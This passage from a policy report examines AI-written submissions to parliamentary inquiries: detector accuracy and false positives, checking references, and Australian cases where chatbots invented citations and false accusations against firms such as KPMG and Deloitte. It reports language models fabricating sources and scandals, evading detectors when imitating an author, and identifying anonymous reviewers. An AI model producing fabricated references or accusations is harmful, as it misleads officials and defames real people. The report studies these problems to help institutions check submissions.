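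Free tools can be far worse. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on research by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, the commercial detectors in the same research were less accurate on passages under 50 words. Many comments from mass campaigns are that short.

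Detectors miss machine-written text much more often than they flag human writing by mistake, and how much they miss depends on the prompt. In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors caught nearly all the text a model wrote from a simple request. They missed between 10% and 18% of the text it wrote when it had five samples of an author's work to imitate.

How often a detector misses AI-generated text depends partly on which model the person used. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and had 23 model versions reduce each one to its key points and write it out again. A submitter who gives a chatbot some notes and asks for a letter is doing something similar. They ran a sample of the rewrites through the detector Pangram, along with 5,000 untouched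 abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged one of the untouched abstracts, but it labelled 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta, as fully human.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, setting each to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. They then ran 23 detectors together, one for each model version. These caught nearly all the AI rewrites, but their false flags added up to about 12% of the human abstracts.

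Pangram retired the version they tested in September 2026, and Desai and colleagues found that a later one caught 97% of texts written entirely by a model. Catching those is easier than spotting rewrites, and the next Muse-Glimmer may defeat the new version too. A body that buys a detector would have to retest it whenever a major model comes out. It would also have to test it on submissions, since all of these tests used other kinds of writing, such as abstracts, stories, reviews and news.

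### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unfairness in AI detectors comes from a 2023 experiment, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025). Detectors of the time flagged as AI-generated more than half of a set of essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English test, but were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. The likely reason is that people writing in a second language often use common words in common patterns, which gives their text low perplexity.

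According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, replied that its detector treated the two groups differently only on texts under 300 words. Many submissions to inquiries are shorter than that, so this is not very reassuring. There is also anecdotal evidence that both detectors and people mistake autistic writing for AI.

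More recent results vary widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. Across 13 detectors, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. The same corrections raised the AI score on some detectors and lowered it on others, so a migrant who pays an editor can't know whether the corrections will reduce the risk of being wrongly flagged.

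The tests don't establish that the best detectors' near-zero false-positive rates hold for non-native writers, though they may well hold for many. Epoch AI chose well-known authors. Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts out of their false-positive count because they suspected that some were machine-translated. A committee submission written in Vietnamese and translated by software is the kind of text they left out.

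### Light editing

Many submitters write a draft themselves and ask a chatbot to fix the grammar. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested a similar case on abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of them after a light AI edit. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% for Pangram and 49% for GPTZero.

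Whether these flags are mistakes is debatable, because they correctly identify text that a model touched but mislead a reader who wants to know whether the named person wrote it. Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI prose. Some of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used include any text that has passed through a model, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram labels text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold.

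Staff who use a detector must also decide whether to count "mixed" verdicts as evidence of AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-positive rate was very low for its plain "AI" label, but rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results. A secretariat that counts these results to catch more AI use will therefore also wrongly accuse more people.

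### What a flag means among 20,000 submissions

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few people used AI. Suppose a planning authority receives 20,000 submissions and has a detector that catches 90% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. The table shows the results if 5% of the submissions are machine-written and if 30% are.

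| Machine-written share | Machine texts found | Machine texts missed | Human writers accused | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (1,000 texts) | 900 | 100 | 950 | 51% |
| 30% (6,000 texts) | 5,400 | 600 | 700 | 11% |

In the first case the detector wrongly flags 950 human writers and correctly flags 900 machine texts, so a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The detector is no worse than in the second case, but there are 19,000 human writers it could wrongly flag instead of 14,000, and far fewer machine texts to find.

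If *p* is the machine-written share, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the proportion of correct flags is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With this detector, half the flags are wrong when *p* is about 5.3%.

The result depends heavily on the 5% false-positive rate, which is close to Originality.ai's in Epoch AI's test but much higher than Pangram's. If the authority's detector wrongly flagged only one human text in 5,000, as Pangram did with the abstracts, it would flag about four of the 19,000 human texts. But it would detect only about 200 of the 1,000 machine texts if everyone who used AI had used a model like Muse-Glimmer.

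A low false-positive rate also doesn't protect people who had a chatbot tidy their own writing. If 4,000 of the 20,000 did so, and the detector flagged 64% of them, as Pangram did with the edited abstracts, it would flag 2,560 people for something that Australia's antisemitism royal commission allows in its fact sheet.

### Estimating the share across a whole collection

If an authority only wants to know how much of what it received is machine-written, it can estimate the share without accusing anyone. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates this share for 687,241 complaints sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, between January 2022 and August 2024.

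The method compares word frequencies. Suppose a word appears in 2% of sentences people wrote before ChatGPT and 12% of sentences a model wrote on the same subject. If it appears in 4% of sentences in a new batch, a mixture of 80% human and 20% machine sentences would explain that. A single word is unreliable evidence, so the researchers use many at once and find the mixture that fits them best.

The method gave an estimate of 1.5% for complaints from before ChatGPT, when the true figure was almost certainly zero. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024. These are shares of the text, not of the people complaining, and they are now more than two years old.

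Liang and colleagues also tested the method on mixtures of human-written and machine-written complaints in known proportions. Its estimates were about two percentage points too high each time, which would put the last figure nearer 16%. But the method can't reliably detect machine text that people have edited heavily, so the researchers suggest treating their results as a minimum.

Estimates for a whole collection of texts can also show which groups use AI more. The estimated share of AI-written text was 19.9% in areas where fewer people have degrees and 17.4% elsewhere. The difference is small and is between areas rather than individuals, but it suggests that a rule against AI drafting would not mainly affect well-educated people.

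The planning authority could get a similar estimate from an ordinary detector. In the first row of the table, the detector flags 1,850 of 20,000 submissions, or 9.25%, and about half of those flags are wrong. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate from 9.25% and dividing by 0.85 (the 90% catch rate minus the 5% false-positive rate) still gives the true share, 5%.

Using a detector only works if the authority knows the detector's error rates on the kind of submissions it receives. It can measure false positives by running the detector on submissions from before November 2022, which should contain almost no chatbot text. Pew Research Center used a similar baseline in its study of 490,000 web pages, and the detector flagged about 1% or fewer of the pages from before ChatGPT. The share of AI-generated text that a detector catches is harder to measure because it depends on which models people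 used.

The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on every comment in two recent FCC proceedings. The institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that Pangram classed 131 of the 144 comments as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The comments came mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so the result is weak evidence about proceedings that draw mass campaigns. Pangram could also have missed some AI use.

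One of the comments in between came from the satellite operator Embratel. Pangram scores long documents in overlapping sections. The first seven sections of this filing, which cover the company's background and main arguments, scored 4% or less. Several later sections scored above 50%, and a numbered list of proposals scored 79%. Embratel's lawyers may have written the core of the filing and had a model draft the more routine parts, in which case neither "human" nor "AI" describes it well.

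### Leftover traces

Submitters sometimes leave in a chatbot's opening remark, such as an offer of a revised version, or a link whose address contains a tag naming ChatGPT. Readers can interpret these traces without software, and the opening remark is fairly good evidence that someone pasted a chatbot's answer.

The tag in a link is much weaker evidence. It suggests that somebody found the page through ChatGPT, but the submitter may have read the page and written every word of the submission. A colleague might also have sent them the link.

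Human-written comments can also contain apparent traces of AI. Some of the human comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan began with "[Insert Comment Here]", probably because an advocacy group had sent out a form and people forgot to delete the instruction. Only 29% of Weiss's readers correctly judged one such comment to be human.

The absence of traces is even weaker evidence of who wrote a text. Nakajima and Mizuno found chatbot openings or closing remarks in only 349 of 91,953 rewrites, or 0.4%. They had told the models to return only the abstract, so ordinary users probably see more of these remarks. But users can delete one in a few seconds, so staff who rely on traces will mostly catch people who were in a hurry.

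### What parliaments do

New Zealand's select committees, the groups of MPs who examine proposed laws, do not run submissions through an AI detector. David Wilson, the clerk of the parliament, told a student magazine this, Moskovitz reports in *The Robots Are Coming For Your Parliament*. No rule bans the use of AI or requires a human to write a submission. Wilson's team relies on the committees' subject experts, and people who send in inaccurate material are unlikely to be invited to speak.

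The Australian Senate had no routine tool in 2024 either. iTnews reported that the Senate's clerk, Richard Pye, hoped a trial of Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant built on a language model, might lead to a way of flagging AI-generated submissions as they came in. This was optimistic at the time, given GPT-4o's score of 55%, but such flagging would be technically feasible with the models of late 2026. Both parliaments may have changed their practice since.

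Nakajima and Mizuno report that in 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran the detector Pangram on every paper in one of its tracks and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. A parliament that wants to hear from the public has less reason than a conference to set rules on authorship and turn away people who break them.

Checking submissions with outside software raises privacy problems. By 2024, Australian parliamentary staff who opened tools like ChatGPT saw a warning to enter only public information. Submissions are not public until a committee publishes them, so to check them before then, staff would need a tool that keeps the text confidential.

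The same models can also threaten the anonymity of people who ask a committee to withhold their names. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 who had written each of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, and it named the right person for 55% of them. The method works on people who have published a lot. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it reported not knowing at all. A well-known engineer who wants to report a fault anonymously might therefore have a chatbot rewrite the submission, which gives partial protection but makes a detector more likely to flag it as AI-generated.

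### What a positive finding would justify

Even when a detector correctly identifies a submission as written by a language model, the factual claims in the submission may be true, and the person who sent it may sincerely hold all the views it expresses.

In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked people to write mock comments on a proposed policy, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model found the task easier, whatever their level of education, and reviewers rated their comments higher, but they did not report understanding the policy any better. A polished submission is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the writer has mastered the subject, though it is not evidence of insincerity.

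A committee might care more about who supplied the ideas than who supplied the wording. Desai and colleagues also tested this, and when a person had provided the ideas and a model had written the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person in 99% of cases. A tool like this might distinguish the parent worried about fireworks from someone who typed a one-line request and sent whatever came back. But nobody has shown that it works on submissions. The second person may also have read the model's argument and agreed with it, much as people sign petitions that somebody else wrote.

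The Brookings essay on rulemaking suggests that an alert might lead agency staff to read a comment with some scepticism, but doubts that this would be reasoned or fair. Its fairness depends largely on how staff use the alert. The 950 people in the example lose almost nothing if staff use flags to decide whose references to look up first, but if staff discard flagged submissions, they lose their say because of a number they can't inspect or answer. Checking flagged submissions first could still miss a false reference, because Alan, the retired driver in the imaginary bus inquiry, could type the rest of his letter himself and paste in only the reference.

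Claude wrote the Technology Policy Institute's entire article about the FCC comments from prompts by the institute's president, Scott Wallsten, as a note at the top discloses. A good detector would probably flag the whole article, but anyone who doubts its figures would still have to check them against the 144 comments.

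## Checking the facts and references in a submission

Checking a submission's references takes longer than running an AI detector, but staff can show the result to the submitter. If a cited paper doesn't exist, anyone can repeat the search and fail to find it. The check works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the text, so staff don't have to work out which first.

Checking references only covers claims that rest on a named source. A farmer's account of turbine noise at night has no reference to look up, so staff can test it only by asking questions or comparing it with other evidence.

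### Tracing a reference

Staff start by listing every source the submission relies on, with the claim it supports next to it. They can easily miss sources mentioned in passing rather than in footnotes, such as "a 2018 government report". Some citations are also hard to check. In *Submission to the NSW Joint Houses Inquiry into Emissions*, Smith (2025) supports one sentence about the underestimated emissions of renewable energy by naming the International Energy Agency, the Australian National Audit Office and the World Bank, each with a year. This format is common in academic writing and is not a sign of a problem, but a checker needs the reference list to identify the three reports and must then open them all to see which part of the sentence each one supports.

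The next step is to look up any identifiers in the reference. Most recent journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the article's page when entered at doi.org. Books have ISBNs, and court judgments have citations that can be searched in legal databases. A DOI that leads to a different article or to nothing doesn't prove that the work is imaginary, because the submitter may have mistyped it.

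Staff then search for the exact title, in quotation marks, in a scholarly index such as Google Scholar. If that fails, they can check the author's list of publications and the journal's contents page for that year. The contents page often shows whether the reference is correct. If the reference gives pages 211 to 229 and the contents page lists a different article there, the reference is wrong as written. A failed search is strong evidence that a 2021 journal article does not exist, but a 1987 departmental report may exist only on paper.

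If the work exists, someone has to open it and compare the relevant passage with the claim. Suppose Alan, the retired driver in the imaginary bus inquiry, wrote that bus cuts double missed appointments everywhere, and cited a real study which found that patients in one town missed slightly more appointments after a route closed. His reference would pass every earlier step, even though the study doesn't support his claim.

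Finally, staff can ask the submitter for a copy or a link. An honest submitter can often fix the problem in one email, but staff should check the reply as carefully as the original, as a case from August 2026 shows. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British organisation, had run an A$3.48 million trial of age-checking technology, and Australia's communications minister had published the resulting report in support of the country's social media ban for children under 16. The Guardian found six faulty citations in one part of that report, according to Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026). The organisation sent the newspaper an explanation and new references, but the years, authors and journal titles did not match the citations they were supposed to correct.

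### Invented works, misdescribed works and typing errors

A typing error in a reference usually affects one detail. Once someone corrects it, the reference matches a real source that supports the claim. An invented reference tends to have several wrong details, even though each looks plausible. For example, the journal is real and the author works in the field, but that author never published that article there. When a submission misdescribes a real work, every detail of the reference may be correct, and only someone who reads the source will notice the error.

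The age-checking report had several of these faults. Some DOIs led to the wrong article or to none. Some combinations of author, journal and year matched nothing, and some real sources did not support the report's claims. The report listed one article as accessed in March 2025, but the article came out in June. One of the article's lead authors told The Guardian that the report had summarised it wrongly and that "Jamil", whom the report named as the main author, had nothing to do with it. Staff could quickly correct the name and date, but the article would still not support the report's claim.

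The organisation said it had used ChatGPT to reword and shorten some paragraphs but not to produce content or citations. It admitted this use only after The Guardian found four links with tags naming ChatGPT. It said those links were correct. If they were, the tags did not help identify the faulty references, which had to be found by checking.

The three kinds of fault call for different responses. A committee can correct a typing error and keep relying on the source. It can still use a misdescribed study for what the study found. An invented work leaves the claim with no support and gives staff a reason to check every other reference in the document. None of these faults proves an intention to deceive, and a claim with an invented reference may still be true. For example, bus cuts may well cause people to miss hospital appointments, even though the 2019 study by Alan cited for this claim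 does not exist.

### Rainforest Reserves Australia

Rainforest Reserves Australia is a conservation charity that began by planting trees. It now campaigns against wind, solar and battery projects and supports nuclear power. It often writes to governments. Its *Submissions to Government* lists documents from December 2022 onwards, on subjects including greenwashing, nuclear energy and individual wind farms. Anne Smith, a volunteer with a PhD on resilience in communities affected by crises, wrote some of the later ones, including the August 2025 submission to the New South Wales inquiry on fossil fuel emissions.

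Two of the group's other submissions that year got it into trouble. One, to the Queensland government, opposed Moonlight Range, a $1 billion wind farm planned near Rockhampton. The other, Submission 14 to the Senate's climate inquiry, was 78 pages long, among the longest the committee received. According to Drilled, a climate news outlet that also made a submission, Submission 14 referred to a wind farm and scientific articles that do not exist.

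Scholars also said that the group had misrepresented their work. Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and Additional Information* records that on 28 October 2025 the committee received a formal reply to Submission 14 from Robert Brulle, an American sociologist who studies organised opposition to climate policy. When journalists asked the group about its use of AI, it sent them a 1,500-word answer. Downie writes that the group later acknowledged using AI to help produce that answer too.

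The group appeared before the committee in Melbourne on 12 November. Senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah asked its vice-president, Steven Nowakowski, about the Queensland submission and said seven of its 15 references were "completely false". One was listed as a 2018 report by Queensland's EPA on contamination at the Oakey wind farm. She said Queensland had no EPA and there was no Oakey wind farm. According to RenewEconomy's *'Sloppy', 'misleading', and funded by whom?*, Nowakowski replied, "I didn't write it," and called the question a distraction from the major issue.

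Oakey, however, is a real Queensland town known for groundwater contamination from firefighting foam at an army base. A search for "Oakey" and "contamination" would have returned many genuine results. Someone checking the submission would have had to look for the report itself, or for the wind farm, to discover the problem.

The group said in its defence that a person had written the text and AI had edited it. This may be sincere. A model asked to make a draft more authoritative can add a reference, and a writer who thinks of the job as editing may not check whether the model has added facts. But the explanation doesn't excuse the references, since the group sent them to a government under its own name.

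Chris Uhlmann, a former political editor at the national broadcaster who appeared with the group, objected that the senator was "accusing a community organisation of disinformation for making an error". His complaint would be fair if one footnote were wrong, but if the senator's count was right, nearly half the list was false, and anyone who opened the sources would very likely have noticed. The group later conceded that "minor factual corrections may be necessary in any large, evolving data set" but insisted that its broader claims were accurate.

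The Queensland government had cancelled the wind farm earlier that year, and Ananda-Rajah told the group that its false evidence had led to the cancellation, but the hearing did not establish this. Nowakowski said that local people had opposed the project independently, and the group had also run a petition and an online portal where others could object. He also said that, to his knowledge, the government had not contacted the group about the questionable references before making its decision. An email asking for a copy of the Oakey report would have raised the problem.

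### How often references are false

A wider Guardian investigation published in September 2026 found at least 39 documents submitted to Australian parliamentarians that misdescribed scientific research or cited nonexistent works, according to Agence Science-Presse's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026). In some of them, AI appeared to have generated most of the sources.

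The figure of thirty-nine is a minimum, and it can't be converted to a rate without the number of sound documents. It also combines invented works with misdescribed ones, and misdescription can happen without AI.

Jake Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health and checked all 176 references. They found that 35 (20%) did not exist. Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45%) contained errors, most often a wrong or dead DOI. The experiment was widely reported, including by Mallett (2025) in *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*. That headline is misleading because "more than half" includes the real references that contained errors.

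The rate also depended on the subject. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, which has been studied extensively, but 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. Submissions often concern subjects with much less published research, such as a single wind farm or bus route.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it would be a mistake to apply the 20% figure to a submission drafted in late 2026 with a model that searches the web. False references still occur, though. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, describes false citations in a report by the consulting firm KPMG and a warning from GPTZero that such errors were becoming more common. GPTZero sells software for checking text, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the KPMG errors occurred even though a firm that large can presumably afford good models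 and people to check their output.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long reference list. If a model invents one reference in a hundred and a submitter takes 20 from it without checking, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is false.

### From a submission to an official report

A false reference does little damage if nobody relies on the submission, but it does more harm when a committee repeats the claim in its own report, because readers assume that parliamentary staff have checked it.

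Committee reports often cite research second-hand. The first chapter of the climate committee's report states that people who share misinformation typically agree with its politics already, and attributes this to "research cited by DIGI", the Digital Industry Group, an association that wrote the Australian industry's code on misinformation (Australian Senate). There is no reason to think the research is false, but anyone who reads only that sentence won't learn who did it. A journalist might then attribute the finding to a Senate committee without mentioning the original study.

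Once an invented title appears on a parliament's website, later checks become harder, because a search for the title returns a result that a hurried checker may take as proof that the work exists. Language models that search the web can make the same mistake. Checkers therefore have to find the work itself, not just a mention of it in another document.

Official publication has not reliably meant that anyone checked a document's facts and references. The age-checking report circulated for about a year before The Guardian's analysis. Týden.cz reports that the consulting firm Deloitte had to repay part of the A$440,000 the Australian government paid for a report that contained non-existent papers and invented material from a court judgment. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official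 documents. In Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026), a reprint of the news agency's article, a professor of regulation and governance at the Australian National University warned that if this continues, parliamentarians risk making decisions on evidence that does not exist.

A committee could reduce the risk by citing the original source alongside the submission, but only after a staff member has opened that source. If no one has, the committee's report could attribute the claim to the submitter.

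### What checking would cost

The climate inquiry's 243 submissions are a realistic number for estimating how long checks would take. They averaged about ten pages, according to Drilled, though many were a single page. The estimate assumes an average of ten references per submission, or 2,430 in total. It also assumes three minutes to find out whether a work exists and another 12 to read the relevant part and compare it with the claim. These are guesses, and a secretariat could replace them with its own figures after timing a few dozen checks.

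Checking everything would take about 608 hours, or 16 weeks for one person working 37.5 hours a week. A team of four with no other duties would need about four weeks, but the committee held its first hearing 17 days after submissions closed. Checking only whether each cited work exists would take about 122 hours, or a little over three weeks for one person.

If the secretariat can spare only one person for a week, it has to check a sample. The table compares three ways of using that week against checking that every reference exists. It gives the chance that each method misses a document with 15 references if seven are invented, as Ananda-Rajah said of the Queensland submission, and if only one is.

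| Method, checking only whether works exist | References checked | Hours | Missed if 7 of 15 are false | Missed if 1 of 15 is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reference | 2,430 | 122 | 0% | 0% |
| Every reference in 73 random submissions | 730 | 37 | 70% | 70% |
| Three random references from every submission | 729 | 36 | 12% | 80% |
| Every reference in the 24 riskiest submissions | 720 | 36 | 25% (assumed) | 25% (assumed) |

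Choosing whole submissions at random works badly because 170 of the 243 go unread, so a bad submission has a 70% chance of being missed. Checking three references from every submission is much better at finding those with many invented references. If 7 of a submission's 15 references are invented, the chance that all three checked are genuine is 8/15 × 7/14 × 6/13, or about 12%. Checking five references from each submission reduces this to 2% and takes about 61 hours. But if only one of the 15 is false, checking three will miss it four times out of five.

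The last row assumes that staff choose 24 submissions with 30 references each, and that these include three-quarters of the submissions with false references. The result depends on how well staff can guess which submissions those are. They might look for long reference lists, technical claims that could affect a recommendation, and earlier false references from the same submitter. They could also consider disclosures of AI use, which a Senate committee has proposed.

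If staff had selected submissions to check by length, Rainforest Reserves Australia's would have been near the top of the list. They would also have selected an 80-page submission from Advance, a conservative campaign group, including 62 pages of attachments, mostly newspaper clippings. Alan's short letter would not have made the list. Staff should also write down their criteria before they read any submissions. Otherwise, a group whose submission is checked can reasonably suspect that staff selected it for its politics.

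The methods work better together. A secretariat could check three references from every submission, then check the whole list if any of the three is invented. A wrong DOI alone shouldn't trigger the full check, or staff would spend too much time on typing errors. Before the committee finishes its report, staff could also read the source behind every claim it plans to use. Reading 100 sources at 15 minutes each would add 25 hours. The total would be about 61 hours plus the follow-up work, roughly a tenth of the time needed to check everything.

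Reading those last 100 sources protects the report more than any other step in the plan. No other step catches misdescribed works, which pass all the checks in the table. Reading the sources would also catch Alan's single false study if the committee wanted to rely on it. Otherwise, the study would matter much less.

### Who else can check

When committees publish submissions early, opponents read them closely and do some of this checking at no cost to the public. A submitter to a Senate inquiry on enforcing the social media ban pointed out at least two of the false citations in the age-checking report. Allan criticised Rainforest Reserves Australia's citations in *Rainforest Reserves Australia's approach to protecting nature highlights bigger issues*, written on behalf of RE-Alliance, an advocacy organisation that had also written to the climate inquiry. Hancock Prospecting, a mining company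 on the other side of the debate, sent the committee a correction to evidence that the Australian Conservation Foundation had given at a hearing.

Rivals look for mistakes in the submissions they dislike and may exaggerate what they find. A submission on an obscure subject with no organised opponents may escape this scrutiny. Staff can use rivals' complaints to decide what to check first, but they still have to look up the references themselves.

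People named in a submission can often settle a question faster than anyone else. Invented references often use the names of real researchers, who can confirm in one line that they never wrote the paper. The climate committee's list shows that criticised people or organisations replied to 20 of the 243 submissions, but most researchers will never learn that a submission has cited them unless staff write to them.

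Other academics sometimes notice false references because they know the field. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page credits Australian academics with finding the problems in the Deloitte report. A parliamentary library can provide the same help more dependably, since it already subscribes to journals and employs people who trace obscure documents for members. Librarians would be most useful for checking references to old departmental reports that don't appear in a web search.

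Software can do much of the early work. In seconds, a program can extract the reference list, try each DOI and compare the title, authors and year with a publisher's database. A language model with web access can search for works without a DOI and open the ones that are free to read. These checks need only the references, so staff can run them without uploading the submission. This avoids most of the privacy problem with AI detectors, although an unusual reference list could still help someone identify who wrote a confidential document.

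These tools will wrongly report some genuine works as missing, particularly old reports, local studies and articles in small journals. A model may also misread a source, or accept a title just because another document mentions it. The tool should therefore show where it searched and quote the passage it relied on, so that staff can repeat the search before anyone writes to a submitter about an invented reference.

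## Publishing and correcting false claims protected by parliamentary privilege

If staff miss an invented accusation in a submission, the committee may publish a serious falsehood about a real person or company, and the target can't sue the writer over it. This happened in Australia in 2023. Information Age described it as probably the first time a parliamentary committee had to deal with generative AI in submissions.

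### The 2023 consultancy inquiry

The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services opened an inquiry on 22 June 2023 into alleged misconduct at Australia's large accounting, audit and consultancy firms. PwC, one of the "Big Four" alongside Deloitte, EY and KPMG, had breached its confidentiality obligations. The committee asked for submissions by 31 August and received 83, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1*, the introduction to the committee's report.

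News reports often called this a Senate inquiry. The Senate had its own inquiry into consulting, and Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* for that inquiry lists a submission from three of the same academics, which may explain the confusion.

James Guthrie, an emeritus professor of accounting at Macquarie University, and four other academics wrote Submissions 32 and 33 to the joint committee. They wanted parliament to split up the big firms and regulate them more strictly. Guthrie had used Google Bard, a chatbot since renamed Gemini, to look for examples of misconduct. He had been using it for only a week, according to Cyber Daily's *Researchers apologise to big 4 consultancy firms for false AI-based accusations* (2023).

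Bard produced case studies that falsely implicated the firms in scandals. Information Age and the consulting trade article *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* (2023) describe six of the false claims.

| Firm | False claim | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG | It was involved in wage theft at 7-Eleven, and several partners resigned | Its only work for 7-Eleven was a data integration project, and no partners left over the supposed scandal |
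| KPMG | It audited the Commonwealth Bank during a financial planning scandal | It had never been the bank's auditor |
| Deloitte | It advised National Australia Bank (NAB) on a scheme to defraud customers | There was no "Deloitte NAB financial planning scandal" |
| Deloitte | The liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed builder, were suing it over failed audits | It was Probuild's administrator, not its auditor, and faced no such lawsuit |
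| Deloitte | It audited the café chain Patisserie Valerie and falsified the accounts | Grant Thornton audited the chain |
| Deloitte | It was Westpac's auditor at the time of a scandal | It had never audited Westpac |

Some of these claims looked plausible because they linked the wrong firm to a real company's collapse. The committee published the original submissions even though they cited Bard as a source.

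Deloitte's general counsel, Tala Bennett, wrote to the committee listing the errors and asking how it would correct them. KPMG's chief, Andrew Yates, complained about "obviously incorrect information" on the public record and said it could affect the livelihoods of more than 10,000 staff.

Guthrie apologised in a letter on behalf of all the authors. He said he now realised that AI could produce "authoritative-sounding output that can be incorrect, incomplete or biased". In their revised submission, the authors attributed the errors to Guthrie's use of Bard, although all of them had put their names to the original.

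iTnews reported that one submission had to be withdrawn, but Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* for the joint inquiry shows that the committee replaced both. It lists the originals as "superseded". Next to them are replies to both submissions from KPMG, EY, PwC and Guthrie, and a reply from Deloitte to Submission 32.

Senator Richard Colbeck raised the case at Senate estimates in 2024. According to iTnews, he said the accused party came forward only after publication to say, "Hey, this wasn't us". He noted that parts of the submission written without AI were sound and that secretariats have limited capacity to check submissions. He was concerned that the committee had published the claims under privilege and left the accused party to show that the alleged events had not happened.

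The joint committee presented its final report on 7 November 2024, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Ethics and Professional Accountability*. Its members therefore had about a year to discount the false claims before they made recommendations. Dealing with an error is much harder for a committee that learns of it a week before its report is due, or a week after.

### What the immunity covers

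Australian law protects submitters earlier than the Parliament's guidance on acceptance suggests. Section 16 of the *Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987* includes in "proceedings in Parliament" both preparing a document for submission to a committee and submitting it. The chapter on witnesses in the Senate's practice manual confirms that the law protects people when they submit a document, even if the committee does not accept it.

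Acceptance still matters because the committee can then treat the document as evidence. Under section 3 of the Act, a committee can order that a written statement count as evidence as if its author had given it in person. This helps bring the author under the rules that protect witnesses from retaliation.

In its instructions for a 2024 Senate inquiry into AI, the Parliament of Australia told submitters not to release an accepted submission without the committee's permission, and warned that privilege would not protect it if they did. This advice is also sensible for people who might otherwise circulate a draft.

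Section 16(3) stops a lawsuit by barring anyone from offering evidence or argument in court about parliamentary proceedings in order to question or rely on the truth, motive or good faith of anything in them. It also bars anyone from using the proceedings to attack or establish a person's credibility, or asking the court to draw conclusions from them.

To win a defamation case over Submission 32, KPMG would have had to show the court what the academics told the committee and argue that it was defamatory, which the Act forbids. An email in which one of the academics admitted making everything up would not have helped KPMG, because the immunity applies whether a submission is careful, careless or dishonest.

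KPMG also could not have sued over the committee's decision to publish. The Parliamentary Papers Act 1908 lets committees authorise publication of evidence they receive, and documents published that way have absolute privilege (Parliament of Australia, *Parliamentary privilege relating to documents*).

Journalists have a narrower defence to defamation under section 10 of the 1987 Act, which covers fair and accurate reports of proceedings at a committee meeting if the journalist does not adopt the allegation as their own. An article based only on a downloaded submission that no one discussed at a meeting may not qualify, though the journalist could have other defences.

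### Repeating a claim outside parliament

Suppose a nurse tells a Senate inquiry that Hillview, a care home where she once worked, falsifies its medication records. She believes this because a chatbot gave her a convincing summary of an inspection report that doesn't exist. Hillview can't sue her over the submission.

The nurse then posts the same paragraph on Facebook. Hillview can sue her over the post. Absolute privilege covers what a witness tells a committee but not the same statement made elsewhere, according to Parliament of Australia's *Witnesses*, a section of the House of Representatives' practice manual. She would need an ordinary defence, such as truth, and the imaginary inspection report would not help her. A campaign group runs the same risk if it puts its submission on its own website without the committee's authority.

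The law is less clear if a reporter asks the nurse whether she stands by her submission and she answers, "Every word." She has not repeated the accusation, but anyone who has read the submission knows what she means. Lawyers call this effective repetition, which the Australian Act does not mention. Hillview would need to use the submission to show what "every word" referred to, and section 16(3) restricts that use, so each side would have an argument.

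A submitter who later discovers an error is safer writing to the committee than explaining it on social media. The letter is likely to have the same protection as the original submission, but a post that repeats the accusation does not.

### The UK and New Zealand

All three countries' rules come from Article 9 of the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which Australian and New Zealand statutes date to 1688. Under Article 9, proceedings in Parliament "ought not to be impeached or questioned" in any court. Australia's 1987 Act adopts Article 9 and defines what it covers.

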